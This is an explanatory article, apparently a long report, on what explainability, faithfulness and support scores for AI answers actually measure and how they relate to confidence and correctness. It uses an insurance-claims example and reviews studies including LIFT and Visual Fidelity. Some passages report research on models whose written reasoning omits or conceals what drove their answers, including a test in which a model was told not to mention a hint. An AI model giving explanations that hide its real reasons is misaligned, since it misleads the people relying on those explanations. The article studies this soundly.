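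Across 30 questions about social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.50, Claude 0.30 and GPT-4o 0.34. These scores are too uncertain to rank the models reliably. For example, GPT-4o's medical score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65. In one medical case, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it. All three models are more than two years old, and the helper model sometimes made mistakes. The method also requires hundreds of answers per question, so it suits an audit better than a live claims screen.

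### LIFT: replacing a step in the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. This reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like it does, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) test this in *LIFT* by sabotaging one step of the reasoning at a time.

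Their software replaces a step with an irrelevant fact from a collection of about 350,000, choosing one from the same general subject and rewriting it in the style of the original. The model then writes the rest of the reasoning again. The step's score is the fall in the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

> Score = log(probability with the original reasoning) − log(probability with the altered reasoning)

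If the probability falls from 0.85 to 0.17, the answer has become one-fifth as likely and the score is log 5, or about 1.6. A score of zero means the step made no difference. The score has no upper limit, so it can't be shown as a percentage without conversion. The score for a whole chain of thought is the average over its steps.

One question was whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast kind of rave music, at a funeral. The small model Qwen3-4B gave four sensible steps and the right answer, but every step scored 0.000. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the steps. That may be so, but the question included the information that funerals are sombre and don't usually involve dancing, so the model could have used it to reach the right answer even after a step was sabotaged.

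LIFT is also a training method. The researchers trained three models on reasoning in which a sabotaged step had disrupted the answer, and compared them with versions trained only for accuracy. The table shows the average faithfulness score for the accuracy-only version, then for the LIFT version.

| Model | GSM8K (arithmetic) | SVAMP (arithmetic) | StrategyQA (yes/no questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
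| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 1.04 → 2.01 | 0.07 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 0.54 → 0.98 | 0.09 → 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 0.47 → 0.91 | 0.03 → 0.58 |

LIFT mostly preserved accuracy, although Mistral's fell from 50% to 41% on GSM8K. Preserving accuracy depended on including correct answers in the training. Without them, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness on GSM8K rose to 3.14, but its accuracy was 39%, compared with 87% for the standard LIFT version. In all nine combinations of model and test, the version trained without correct answers had the highest faithfulness score, and no other LIFT version was less accurate.

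The measure gives a low score to a model that detects the planted fact and corrects itself, and a high score to one whose answer changes because of it, though most users would probably prefer the model that recovers.

### Different measures, different verdicts

Shanklin and colleagues construct a small example in which three measures disagree about the same three explanations. A model gives its answer a probability of 1 when it has four features, A to D. Removing one feature at a time lowers the probability by 0.60 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.05 for D. One explanation assigns exactly those scores. It is perfect on *infidelity*, the average squared gap between the changes an explanation predicts and the changes that occur. The other two explanations assign different scores. The deletion tests use only each explanation's top two features.

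| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C and D | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The explanation with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on both deletion tests. C and D are backups for each other, so removing either one barely lowers the model's output, but removing both lowers it by 0.95. Infidelity is computed in this example by removing only one feature at a time, so it misses the effect of removing both.

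Measures of faithfulness also disagree when applied to real models. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one option, and collected 10,276 cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. An explanation counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases classified 74.4% of the explanations as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to review the rest raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a separate judge, classified 69.7% as faithful.

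The gap was widest for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion, where the panel method passed 97% of the explanations and Sonnet passed 54%. Young attributes this to the phrase search needing only a mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the hint served as a reason. The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet.

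In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found that two faithfulness measures gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations they compared. Some of this disagreement may come from the cut-off for one measure, which produced a graded score, because the researchers labelled only the top quarter of its scores faithful. If the other measure had labelled three-quarters of the explanations faithful, the two would have disagreed on at least half.

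Training models to do better on one faithfulness test and then scoring them on another can show whether the two tests measure the same thing. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Training on a test that changes the written reasoning, such as by inserting a mistake or cutting it short, improved the score on another test of the same kind in only 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step improved the other tests in 47 of 55 cases. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that a measure based on removing the chain of thought gave the lower score to the more faithful of two models.

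Some measures agree with each other. *DocXEval* (2026) compared faithfulness measures for AI systems that read documents and found strong agreement among five of them, though infidelity agreed with none of the others. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), explanations ranked almost identically whether researchers measured the change in an answer's probability or in its logarithm, provided they altered the reasoning in the same way. So what researchers alter probably matters more than which scale they use. An insurer that displays a faithfulness score should at least name the test behind it, and shouldn't compare the score with one from a supplier that uses a different test.

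### A wrong answer with a faithful explanation

Every hint in Young's study pointed to an incorrect option, and Young kept only the cases in which the model switched to it, so all 10,276 answers were wrong. The three methods still classified between 70% and 83% of the explanations as faithful.

Suppose a model would have answered B, which is correct, but the question includes a hint that a professor favours C. The model answers C and accurately explains that it followed the professor's suggestion. A deletion test would confirm this explanation, because the model goes back to B if a tester deletes the hint. The explanation therefore gets a faithfulness score close to the maximum, even though the answer is wrong.

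## Scores for how well an explanation supports the answer

The explanation that the model followed the professor is faithful, but it gives little evidence that C is right. Support scores measure that kind of evidence, regardless of how the model reached its answer. Some are based on whether documents or a picture back up the explanation, and others on whether the explanation, if true, favours the answer over the alternatives.

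If the claims handler's 95% is a support score, it could mean either that the claim file backs up nearly everything in the stated reason or that the stated reason strongly supports rejection, though a sound rejection needs both.

### Checking an answer against documents

Google Cloud's check-grounding service compares a text with up to 200 reference passages, which the developer supplies and Google calls "facts". The service treats each sentence as a claim and skips those that need no evidence, such as "Here is what I found." It compares each remaining claim with the passages and cites any that support it. It returns a score for the whole text and can also return one for each claim.

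The overall score isn't exactly the share of claims that are supported. In Google's examples, two texts that each consist of two supported sentences get 0.99 and 0.95.

A sentence counts as supported only if all of it is correct. "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" counts as unsupported because the year is wrong, even though the founders are correct. The score therefore depends on how the text is divided into sentences. Kate Winslet did star in *Titanic*, but in the text that scored 0.54, the sentence that mentions her also names Brad Pitt, so it gets no citation. If each actor had a separate sentence, the passages would support two claims out of three instead of one out of two, and the score would probably be closer to 0.67.

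The service takes the "facts" as given, even if they are false. In the case where the plumber mixed up two addresses, the report in the file describes a slow leak at someone else's house. If the insurer supplies that report and the policy as its "facts", four sentences that might appear in an explanation would fare as follows:

| Sentence | Do the documents support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
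| The customer's pipe leaked slowly for months. | Yes | No |
| The plumber's report describes a slow leak. | Yes | Yes |
| The policy excludes slow leaks. | Yes | Yes |
| The customer's pipe burst suddenly. | No | Yes |

An explanation consisting of the first and third sentences should score close to 1, even though the first is false and the rejection depends on it. The fourth sentence is true but should score close to 0.

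"The report describes a slow leak" is a safer sentence than "the leak was slow" because it names its source. Google's service can take the named source into account if the developer labels each passage with its author. Given a passage from Wikipedia, the service treats "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital of Ontario" as supported, but gives a lower score to a sentence that attributes the same claim to the Government of Ontario. An insurer could require its explanations to name their sources, though a busy handler may not notice the difference in wording.

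Other checking software uses much the same standard. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a claim "faithful" if a typical reader would agree that it is true "according to the given doc". This does not measure whether an explanation describes the model's reasoning, so a supplier could sell a "faithfulness score" that is really a support score.

The conclusion may not follow even if the documents are true and every sentence scores 1. The policy might exclude slow leaks except those from pipes hidden behind a cabinet. An explanation that left out this exception could justify the wrong decision using only supported sentences. The service might catch the error only if the text also included the decision as a claim, such as "the policy doesn't cover this damage", and the insurer had supplied the clause with the exception.

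### A support score named "confidence"

When a Google Gemini model uses web search to answer, the response can list the pages that support each part of the answer. Older Gemini models also returned a number for each page, in a field named "confidenceScores". Google Cloud's documentation for one programming tool describes the field as the "confidence score of the support references", where 1 is the most confident.

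A developer could easily read that as confidence in the answer. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* is clearer, defining a higher score as higher confidence "that the reference supports the claim".

Current Gemini models don't return these numbers. According to the same page, the list is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later, and developers should ignore it. Google shut down its remaining Gemini 2.0 Flash models on June 1, 2026, according to its release notes, and Google Cloud had given the same retirement date. The documentation for the programming tool, last updated two months before the shutdown, still describes a score for every source and doesn't mention the change. Google Cloud still describes the support score for its separate check-grounding service in a newer version of the page.

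### Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness

He and colleagues designed two scores for people who rely on a model's description of a picture they can't see, for example because they are blind. One score compares the explanation with the picture, and the other compares the explanation with the possible answers.

*Visual Fidelity* is the share of an explanation's visual details that a checking model confirms. A language model first turns the details into yes-or-no questions, worded so that "yes" confirms the detail. A model that can process images then answers each question using the picture. GPT-4o is the default for both steps.

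> Visual Fidelity = questions answered "yes" ÷ all questions

The first model's instructions limit it to questions about things a picture can show. If an explanation mentions a cyclist in a helmet, the model can ask "Is the person wearing a helmet while riding a bicycle?" but not whether the cyclist is worried about head injuries, because nobody could verify that from the picture. The score therefore covers the details in an explanation but not the conclusions it draws from them. It also gives every detail equal weight, so an irrelevant tree in the background counts as much as the clue that decides the answer.

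*Contrastiveness* measures how strongly the explanation implies the chosen answer compared with all the options. The calculation has four steps:

1. GPT-4o hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation, so that the explanation can't score well just by naming its answer.
2. GPT-4o combines the question with each option to make a sentence, such as "The photo reflects the afternoon."
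3. An *entailment model*, which estimates the probability that one text implies another, compares the explanation with each sentence.
4. The software divides the probability for the chosen answer by the sum of the probabilities for all the options.

As a formula, where P is the entailment model's probability:

> Contrastiveness = P(explanation implies chosen answer) ÷ sum over all options of P(explanation implies that option)

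The entailment model scores each option separately, so its probabilities don't have to add up to 1. A vague explanation can strongly imply two incompatible answers, and Contrastiveness is low when that happens.

### The wrong answer "noon"

In the example in which a model chose noon for a photo taken in the afternoon, the options were morning, noon, afternoon and dawn. The explanation stated that the sun was at its highest point, mentioned a clock on a building, and claimed that the light and shadows showed the sun at its peak. He and colleagues gave it five scores:

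| Score | What it measured here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | How strongly the explanation implies the model's answer | 0.98 |
| Informativeness | Whether it adds anything to the question and answer | 1.00 |
| Commonsense plausibility | Whether it agrees with common sense | 0.88 |
| Visual Fidelity | The share of its visual details that the checker confirmed | 0.50 |
| Contrastiveness | How strongly it implies the model's answer, relative to all the options | 0.57 |

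A Visual Fidelity of 0.50 means the checker confirmed half of the details. This would happen, for instance, if the software generated questions only about the clock, which was there, and the shadows, which did not show the sun at its peak.

For Contrastiveness, the entailment model gave noon a probability of 0.98, afternoon 0.72 and morning 0.01:

> 0.98 ÷ (0.01 + 0.98 + 0.72) = 0.57

(The paper's illustration gives no figure for dawn, but it must have been about 0.02 or less for the result to round to 0.57.) Without the time on the clock, the explanation did little to rule out the afternoon. The simulatability score didn't reflect this because it was based only on the 0.98 for noon.

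Neither score gives the chance that noon was right, and neither does combining them. He and colleagues tried the product, the average and the minimum, which for this explanation are about 0.29, 0.54 and 0.50. A designer could show users 29% or 54% for the same explanation, depending on the formula.

The new scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the older scores did across most of the question sets and models in the study.

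### What the three older scores measure

The three older scores come from work on text, and He and colleagues changed two of them considerably. A developer who looks up the original definitions would therefore misread the numbers for "noon".

*Simulatability* originally meant how well an observer can predict a model's output. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a small language model as the observer. It guessed another model's answer to a question with and without the explanation. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. In one example, the question is about when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The explanation reads only "being able to use", which is another of the answer options. It misled the observer and scored −1.

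Many explanations simply give away the answer, which Hase and colleagues call leakage. To stop this from dominating the result, they separated the explanations that let the observer guess the answer without seeing the question:

> Score = ½ × (average for leaking explanations + average for the rest)

The result describes a whole set of explanations. An explanation also counts as successful if it helps the observer predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the model answers "noon" for a photo taken in the afternoon, an explanation that leads the observer to guess "noon" still succeeds. He and colleagues masked the model's answer in the explanation, then replaced the observer's two guesses with a single probability from the entailment model. This gave them a score for each answer, but the score no longer measures how much the explanation helped.

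*Informativeness* originally measured how much new, relevant information an explanation adds. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compared each explanation with an empty restatement. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is a refrigerator, the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Two trained models estimate the probability of the answer, one from the restatement alone and the other from the restatement and the explanation together:

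> REV = log(probability with the explanation) − log(probability with the restatement alone)

If the explanation raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the explanation adds nothing, and a negative score means it doesn't support the answer. Chen and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can have a positive score if its explanation supports it with new information, and that REV therefore can't replace a measure of accuracy.

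The version that produced 1.00 for "noon" is much cruder. GPT-4o breaks the explanation into pieces and discards any that merely repeat the answer. The score is 1 if anything remains and 0 otherwise, so mentioning the clock would have been enough for a 1.00. All four sample explanations in an appendix to the study also score 1, including those for two wrong answers.

*Commonsense plausibility* comes from Vera, a model that Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Vera*, 2023) trained on about 7 million true and false statements. Vera rates how likely a statement is to be correct, from 0 to 1, using only what it learned in training. Liu and colleagues wanted it to catch errors such as ChatGPT's statement that a marble would sink in mercury because the marble is much less dense. The score doesn't measure how convincing a person finds an explanation, which is another meaning of plausibility, though a statement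 that agrees with common sense will often be convincing too.

Liu and colleagues designed Vera for statements that make sense without further context, which an explanation of a photo does not. The explanation may have got 0.88 because it is common sense that the sun is highest around noon and that plenty of buildings have clocks. Vera had no access to the photo, so it could not detect that the shadows were wrong. He and colleagues used Vera without changes, and the low bar it sets for descriptions of pictures may be due more to this use than to the model.

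### When the checker makes mistakes

Visual Fidelity and the document checks depend on models that make mistakes. To measure these mistakes, He and colleagues asked three experts to review the questions and answers for 100 explanations. The experts judged that 95.2% of the questions correctly reflected the explanation and the picture, and that 95.0% of the checker's answers were right.

Those figures are high, but the 100 explanations produced only 210 questions, or about two each. With two questions, Visual Fidelity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one mistake moves it by 50 points. If the checker's mistakes are independent, it would get at least one answer wrong for about 10% of explanations with two questions. A user who sees "50%" can't tell whether the explanation contains a false detail or the checker missed a real one.

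He and colleagues also compared both scores with the judgements of two experts, one of them an author of the paper, on 100 examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For Visual Fidelity, kappa was 0.68 between the two experts and about 0.5 between the experts and the software. For Contrastiveness, it was only 0.46 between the two experts, and 0.44 and 0.39 between the experts and the software. People evidently find it hard to agree on whether an explanation rules out the alternatives, which limits how far anyone can validate a Contrastiveness score.

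The checker may also repeat the mistakes of the model it is checking. GPT-4o was the default checker and also one of the three models that He and colleagues tested, so it checked its own explanations. If it mistook a shadow for a dog when writing the explanation, it could well make the same mistake when asked whether there was a dog. Using a different model should help, and the researchers tried two smaller ones. Visual Fidelity tended to be higher for right answers with all three checkers, but the average gap between right and wrong answers ranged from 6 to 15 points, depending on the checker.

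Checking text against documents also produces errors. Si and colleagues tested models on 12 sets of claims and scored them by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims and has a maximum of 100. Their model, FaithLens, averaged 86.4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1, and the older GPT-4o averaged 76.1. Newer models may do better. FaithLens's scores ranged from 79.0 on one set of news summaries to 92.4 on another kind of text, so an insurer would need to test a checker on its own policies and reports. The labels in such tests can also be wrong. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of their data because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled.

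### How the list of alternatives changes the score

Contrastiveness depends on the options as well as the explanation. If "afternoon", the correct answer, had not been one of the choices for the photo, the score for "noon" would have been 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or 0.99. The explanation would have been just as bad, but the wrong answer would have looked almost certain. If "midday" had been added to the original choices and the explanation implied it as strongly as "noon", the score for "noon" would have dropped to 0.36, even though the two words mean the same thing.

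The insurer could get its 95% if the entailment model assigns the stated reason a 0.90 probability of implying "reject" and a 0.05 probability of implying "pay". Contrastiveness is then 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. If the insurer adds "send an inspector" as a third option, and the reason implies that with a probability of 0.60, the score falls to 58% even though the file and the explanation haven't changed.

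Questions without a fixed list of answers are harder because someone has to invent the alternatives. He and colleagues had GPT-4o write three wrong but believable answers to each open question. To test this approach, they also used it to replace the original alternatives in a multiple-choice set. For a question about a food coating, where the answer was "frosting", they replaced polish, paint and varnish with buttercream, whipped cream and glaze. With the harder alternatives, the gap in average Contrastiveness between right and wrong answers shrank by roughly half for all three models. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.25 to 0.11.

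The prompt that generated these alternatives also included the correct answer. A deployed system wouldn't have it, so it would have to build the list from the model's own answer or from the question alone. That list might omit the correct answer or include it under another name, and either could distort the score.

Hiding the answers in the explanation also causes a problem when the answer is itself the evidence. In one of the study's examples, the model was asked the colour of a pair of pants and correctly answered pink, explaining that the man was wearing pink pajamas. The explanation scored 1.00 for Visual Fidelity but only 0.07 for Contrastiveness, probably because it contained no clue to the colour once the software had hidden the word "pink".

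An explanation can get a high Contrastiveness score without strongly supporting the answer. A correct explanation that some cupcakes had icing on top got 0.39 for simulatability but 0.996 for Contrastiveness, because it implied the other options (butter, mayo and ice cream) even less than the answer.

### Ratings of readability and helpfulness

Some explainability scores only grade the writing. FaithLens writes an explanation and then gives a verdict on whether a document supports a claim. Si and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rate its explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and the average score was 90.4 out of 100. A designer could easily show "Explanation quality 90%" beside the verdict.

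These ratings mostly measure plausibility, because they depend on how an explanation reads to a judge, including the judge's taste. GPT-4.1 gave its own explanations 99.8 for readability, the highest mark of any model in the comparison. That score may be deserved, but it would be better to have another judge confirm it. Si and colleagues ran a separate comparison with human raters on 120 samples. For informativeness, the raters preferred FaithLens in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 12%, but for readability they preferred GPT-4o slightly more often.

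GPT-4.1 rated only explanations of correct verdicts. This makes sense for comparing how well models explain correct verdicts, but the average rating of 90.4 doesn't cover explanations of wrong verdicts, which could be just as fluent. The ratings can also change a good deal while accuracy barely changes. When the researchers did not remove poor explanations from the training data, the average rating fell from 90.4 to 83.4, while the macro-F1 for the verdicts fell only from 86.4 to 85.8.

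In training, Si and colleagues used a stricter test that rewarded an explanation if it led a weaker model to the correct verdict. That test requires knowing the correct verdict in advance, so it can't be used for a new claim on the handler's screen. A readability rating can, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation supports the verdict. The sentence about the slow leak would probably rate well even if the plumber had visited the wrong house.

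## What the two scores together say about correctness

To find out whether its explainability score helps identify bad rejections, an insurer needs to know how often the score was high on past decisions that turned out right and how often it was high on those that turned out wrong.

### One thousand answers

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers. It marks 600 with 90% confidence, and 540 of those are right. It marks the other 400 with 50% confidence, and 200 of those are right. Its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, and it is right 740 times in all.

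Suppose each answer also has an explainability score that is either high or low. If it is high for 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones at both confidence levels, then 378 right and 42 wrong answers in the high-confidence group get a high score. That is 90% right, the accuracy the user already expected. The high-confidence answers with a low explainability score are also 90% right, and the low-confidence answers are 50% right whether their explainability score is high or low, so the second score adds no information about correctness.

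Suppose instead that the score is high for 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, again at both confidence levels:

| Confidence | Explainability | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 432 | 24 | 94.7% |
| High | Low | 108 | 36 | 75% |
| Low | High | 160 | 80 | 66.7% |
| Low | Low | 40 | 120 | 25% |

Odds give the same results more quickly. A high explainability score is twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds that an answer is right. A low score is a third as common among right answers as among wrong ones (20% against 60%), so it divides the odds by three. A low score is therefore stronger evidence than a high one in this example. High-confidence answers start with odds of 9 to 1 of being right, which rise to 18 to 1 with a high explainability score and fall to 3 to 1 with a low one. Low-confidence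 answers start at 1 to 1 and move to 2 to 1 with a high score or 1 to 3 with a low one.

The second score could change which decisions the insurer sends to human review. If the insurer skipped review only for groups of decisions that were at least 92% right, no group based on the confidence value alone would qualify, because the best one is 90% right. With both scores, 456 decisions would skip review, and 24 of them would be wrong.

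### What each combination invites

High scores on both measures suggest that the answer is safe to accept, and in the example it usually is. But both scores can be high for a wrong answer if they depend on the same error. When the plumber mixed up two addresses, the model could be confident because the report was clear, and the explanation could score well because it matched the report.

Three-quarters of the answers with high confidence and a low explainability score are correct, so a user who rejected all 144 because they looked like lucky guesses or seemed to conceal the model's real reasons would discard 108 correct ones. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions from Greek documents, describes one way this can happen. A model gives a correct answer from its training that the supplied text doesn't support.

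In the reverse combination, low confidence with a high explainability score, the explanation raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to 67%. A third of these answers are still wrong, though a reader may be tempted to think that the model is underconfident. A model that follows a professor's bad hint and accurately reports doing so could receive these scores.

If both scores are low, most people would discard the answer. That loses 40 right answers out of 160, which may be acceptable. Whether the user can infer a better answer depends on the number of options. If the insurer can only reject or pay, and rejections in this group are right 25% of the time, then paying would be right 75% of the time. With ten possible answers, the user would know that this one is doubtful but not which other one to choose.

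### Why averaging and multiplying fail

A designer with two percentages may be tempted to combine them into one. Suppose the explainability score in the example shows 95% when it is high and 40% when it is low:

| Confidence | Explainability | Average | Product | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 92.5% | 85.5% | 94.7% |
| 90% | 40% | 65% | 36% | 75% |
| 50% | 95% | 72.5% | 47.5% | 66.7% |
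| 50% | 40% | 45% | 20% | 25% |

The average and the product both put the two middle rows in the wrong order. Both formulas use the size of the explainability score, when the useful information is how much more often right answers get that score than wrong ones do. If right and wrong answers got high scores equally often, the true accuracies would be 90%, 90%, 50% and 50%, but the averages would stay the same. The product also can't be higher than the smaller of the two scores, so a good explanation lowers 90% confidence to 85.5% when it should raise it.

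Multiplying two scores can make sense for other purposes. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) compares research assistants that cite sources. Its support score measures whether the source an assistant cited supports each claim, so an assistant can score well while citing the wrong sources. The study therefore multiplies that score by the share of the correct sources that the assistant cited. This is a reasonable way to rank assistants on their sourcing, but the study didn't measure whether their answers were accurate.

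Some products add scores for different qualities into one total. Responsive (2025), which sells software for writing sales proposals and similar documents, announced a "TRACE Score" for AI-written responses. According to its help page, a response can get up to 20 points each for trustworthiness, relevance, accuracy, completeness and explainability, and a higher total generally means less manual review. A response with zero for accuracy and full marks for everything else would total 80, the same as a response with zero for explainability and full marks for the rest. Sourcing also counts several times, because the definitions of trustworthiness, accuracy and explainability all mention sources, references or citations.

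An insurer that wants to show one number could use the accuracy it observed in past cases for each combination of scores. In the example, this would be 94.7% when both scores are high. That figure would be a proper confidence value, and the insurer could check its calibration on new claims.

### Support and correctness, measured together

The 80% and 40% in the worked example are invented, but some real support scores come fairly close. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares four systems that help a language model answer questions about long past conversations. A judge model, which didn't know the correct answers, checked responses to 240 questions. It counted a response as fully supported only if the conversation backed up every factual claim it could check. The published percentages imply these figures:

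| System | Right answers that were fully supported | Wrong answers that were fully supported | Accuracy if fully supported | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEMem | 80% | 51% | 94% | 80% |
| SimpleMem | 90% | 48% | 89% | 46% |
| MemR³ | 74% | 38% | 89% | 63% |
| NEMORI | 70% | 32% | 89% | 63% |

Fully supported answers were more likely to be right in all four systems, but between a third and a half of the wrong answers were also fully supported. Some of these wrong answers may have been true but incomplete, such as a list with an item missing. QEMem's answers that lacked full support were still right 80% of the time, so a user who assumed they were wrong would usually be mistaken.

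Response length also affects the score, since one unsupported detail is enough to fail a response. NEMORI made 4.9 factual claims per response and QEMem made 2.7. When the judge considered only the claims that made up the final answer, the gap between the two systems shrank from 15.5 points to 2.6.

These figures are rough. The last column includes refusals to answer, which were up to 7% of a system's responses, so it probably overstates how much we can infer about a real answer from missing support. Claude Opus 4.5 both wrote the responses and judged them. When people checked 29 disputed judgements, they found nine errors.

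### Results for the image scores

He and colleagues tested whether their explainability scores for image questions separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured discrimination as the average score on right answers minus the average score on wrong ones, so zero means no separation. They also calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) that would result if a user read each score as the chance that the answer was right. These are averages over three models and three sets of questions:

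| Score | Right minus wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.004 | 0.357 |
| Commonsense plausibility | 0.011 | 0.275 |
| Simulatability | 0.100 | 0.347 |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.106 | 0.279 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.119 | 0.254 |
| Average of Visual Fidelity and Contrastiveness | 0.112 | 0.197 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.149 | 0.233 |
| Product of the two | 0.161 | 0.234 |

The product of the two explainability scores was best at separating right answers from wrong ones, and their average had the lowest calibration error. Neither uses a confidence value. On their own, the new scores were only slightly better at separation than simulatability, an older score. Even the average misestimated accuracy by about 20 points, with errors ranging from 8 points on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday pictures, to 34 on MMMU-Pro, a hard test covering many academic subjects.

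For Qwen2.5-VL on the everyday pictures, informativeness was much like a constant confidence value. Its average was the same for right and wrong answers, even though its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.152.

The worked example may be generous by comparison. If its high scores count as 1 and its low scores as 0, the gap between right and wrong answers is 0.40. The largest gap for any score, model and question set in the study was 0.32. (A well-chosen cut-off between "high" and "low" could widen a gap of that size.)

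For GPT-4o on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photos, explanations for answers marked wrong scored higher on average than explanations for answers marked right on most measures. The gaps were −0.130 for simulatability, −0.113 for informativeness, −0.097 for contrastiveness and −0.082 for the product. Of these negative gaps, only the one for simulatability was statistically significant. The gap for visual fidelity was slightly positive, at 0.024.

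He and colleagues attribute this mainly to the answer key. For example, GPT-4o answered "downtown Toronto" where the key had "tall buildings", so the answer counted as wrong. An expert reviewed 20 of GPT-4o's answers that had been marked wrong but had Visual Fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of them valid. The same check found five valid answers out of 20 for Qwen2.5-VL and three for LLaVA. Both models tend to give shorter, simpler answers.

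That explanation is partly convincing, but mislabelled answers alone would only shrink the gap. Suppose explanations average 0.8 for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones. If half of the answers marked wrong are really right, that group averages 0.7, and the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The gap can turn negative only if the mislabelled answers have better explanations than the answers the key accepted. That may well be true, since someone who names Toronto can point to more than someone who sees tall buildings. But the expert selected answers by Visual Fidelity, the only score whose gap wasn't negative, and didn't recalculate the gaps with a corrected key.

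The study also compared explainability scores with confidence values for LLaVA. On the everyday pictures, the probability of the answer's first token had a gap of 0.252 and an ECE of 0.046. The product of the two explainability scores had a wider gap, 0.320, but a worse ECE, 0.164. On the academic test, the token probability was of little use, with a gap of 0.055 and an ECE of 0.356, while the product had a gap of 0.090 and an ECE of 0.144. The product may be better calibrated there partly because multiplying two fractions gives a low number, and a small model gets most of that test wrong. He and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of score carry different information. That would be a good reason to show both, but comparing them separately doesn't show how accurate the answers are for each of the four combinations of high and low scores.

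### Faithfulness follows confidence more closely than correctness

Faithfulness scores have a weaker link to correctness. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), Liu, Zhang and Lei had a strong model identify which earlier steps in a chain of thought each new step logically needs. They then measured how much the model under test relied on those steps and on others. For example, if an answer follows from steps 3 and 4 but the model's probability for it also depends on step 1, that dependence counts as unfaithful. The unfaithfulness score is the unfaithful share of the model's total dependence on earlier steps.

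Across five models and three sets of questions, less faithful answers were also more uncertain. The rank correlation between unfaithfulness and uncertainty ranged from 0.330 to 0.796, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order. The link held only for unfaithfulness in the final step, and unfaithfulness over the whole chain of reasoning showed no clear connection with uncertainty about the answer.

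Neither version was consistently related to correctness. The researchers used Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random wrong answer is less faithful than a random right one, minus the chance of the reverse. For the final step of the model Qwen3-30B, delta was −0.124 and −0.121 on two sets of mathematics problems and 0.253 on questions that require combining several facts. These values convert to AUROCs of about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.63, so a user who treated unfaithful answers as suspect would have done slightly worse than chance on mathematics.

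On a related measure in the same study, Qwen3-30B's wrong answers unexpectedly depended more heavily than its right answers on the steps that logically supported them, with deltas from 0.254 to 0.525. Perhaps the model could partly guess the easy answers from the question and needed its written steps only for the hard ones. The pattern was weaker in the other models.

The scores would also be hard to use on a screen. Final-step unfaithfulness for Qwen3-30B averaged about 3% on one set of mathematics problems, which a designer could show as "97% faithful". When the researchers told the model that an expert endorsed its answer and instructed it not to mention this, the figure became 95%.

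In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern with a different test. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had other models predict how each would answer a similar case. They counted an explanation as more faithful the more it improved those predictions. Each model also rated its confidence as high, medium or low.

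| Stated confidence | Improvement in predictions from the explanation | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 points | 57.3% |
| Medium | 10.2 points | 58.1% |
| Low | 4.5 points | 67.8% |

Confident answers had more faithful explanations, but they weren't more accurate. The bottom row may be unreliable because the models chose "low" only about 2% of the time. The table also pools very different models and subjects. Explanations were more faithful at high confidence than at medium for the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the pattern was inconsistent among smaller open models. A user of one of the larger models would often see high confidence beside a high faithfulness score. The scores would seem to confirm each other, but on these questions neither would help much in finding the errors.

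### Counting the same evidence twice

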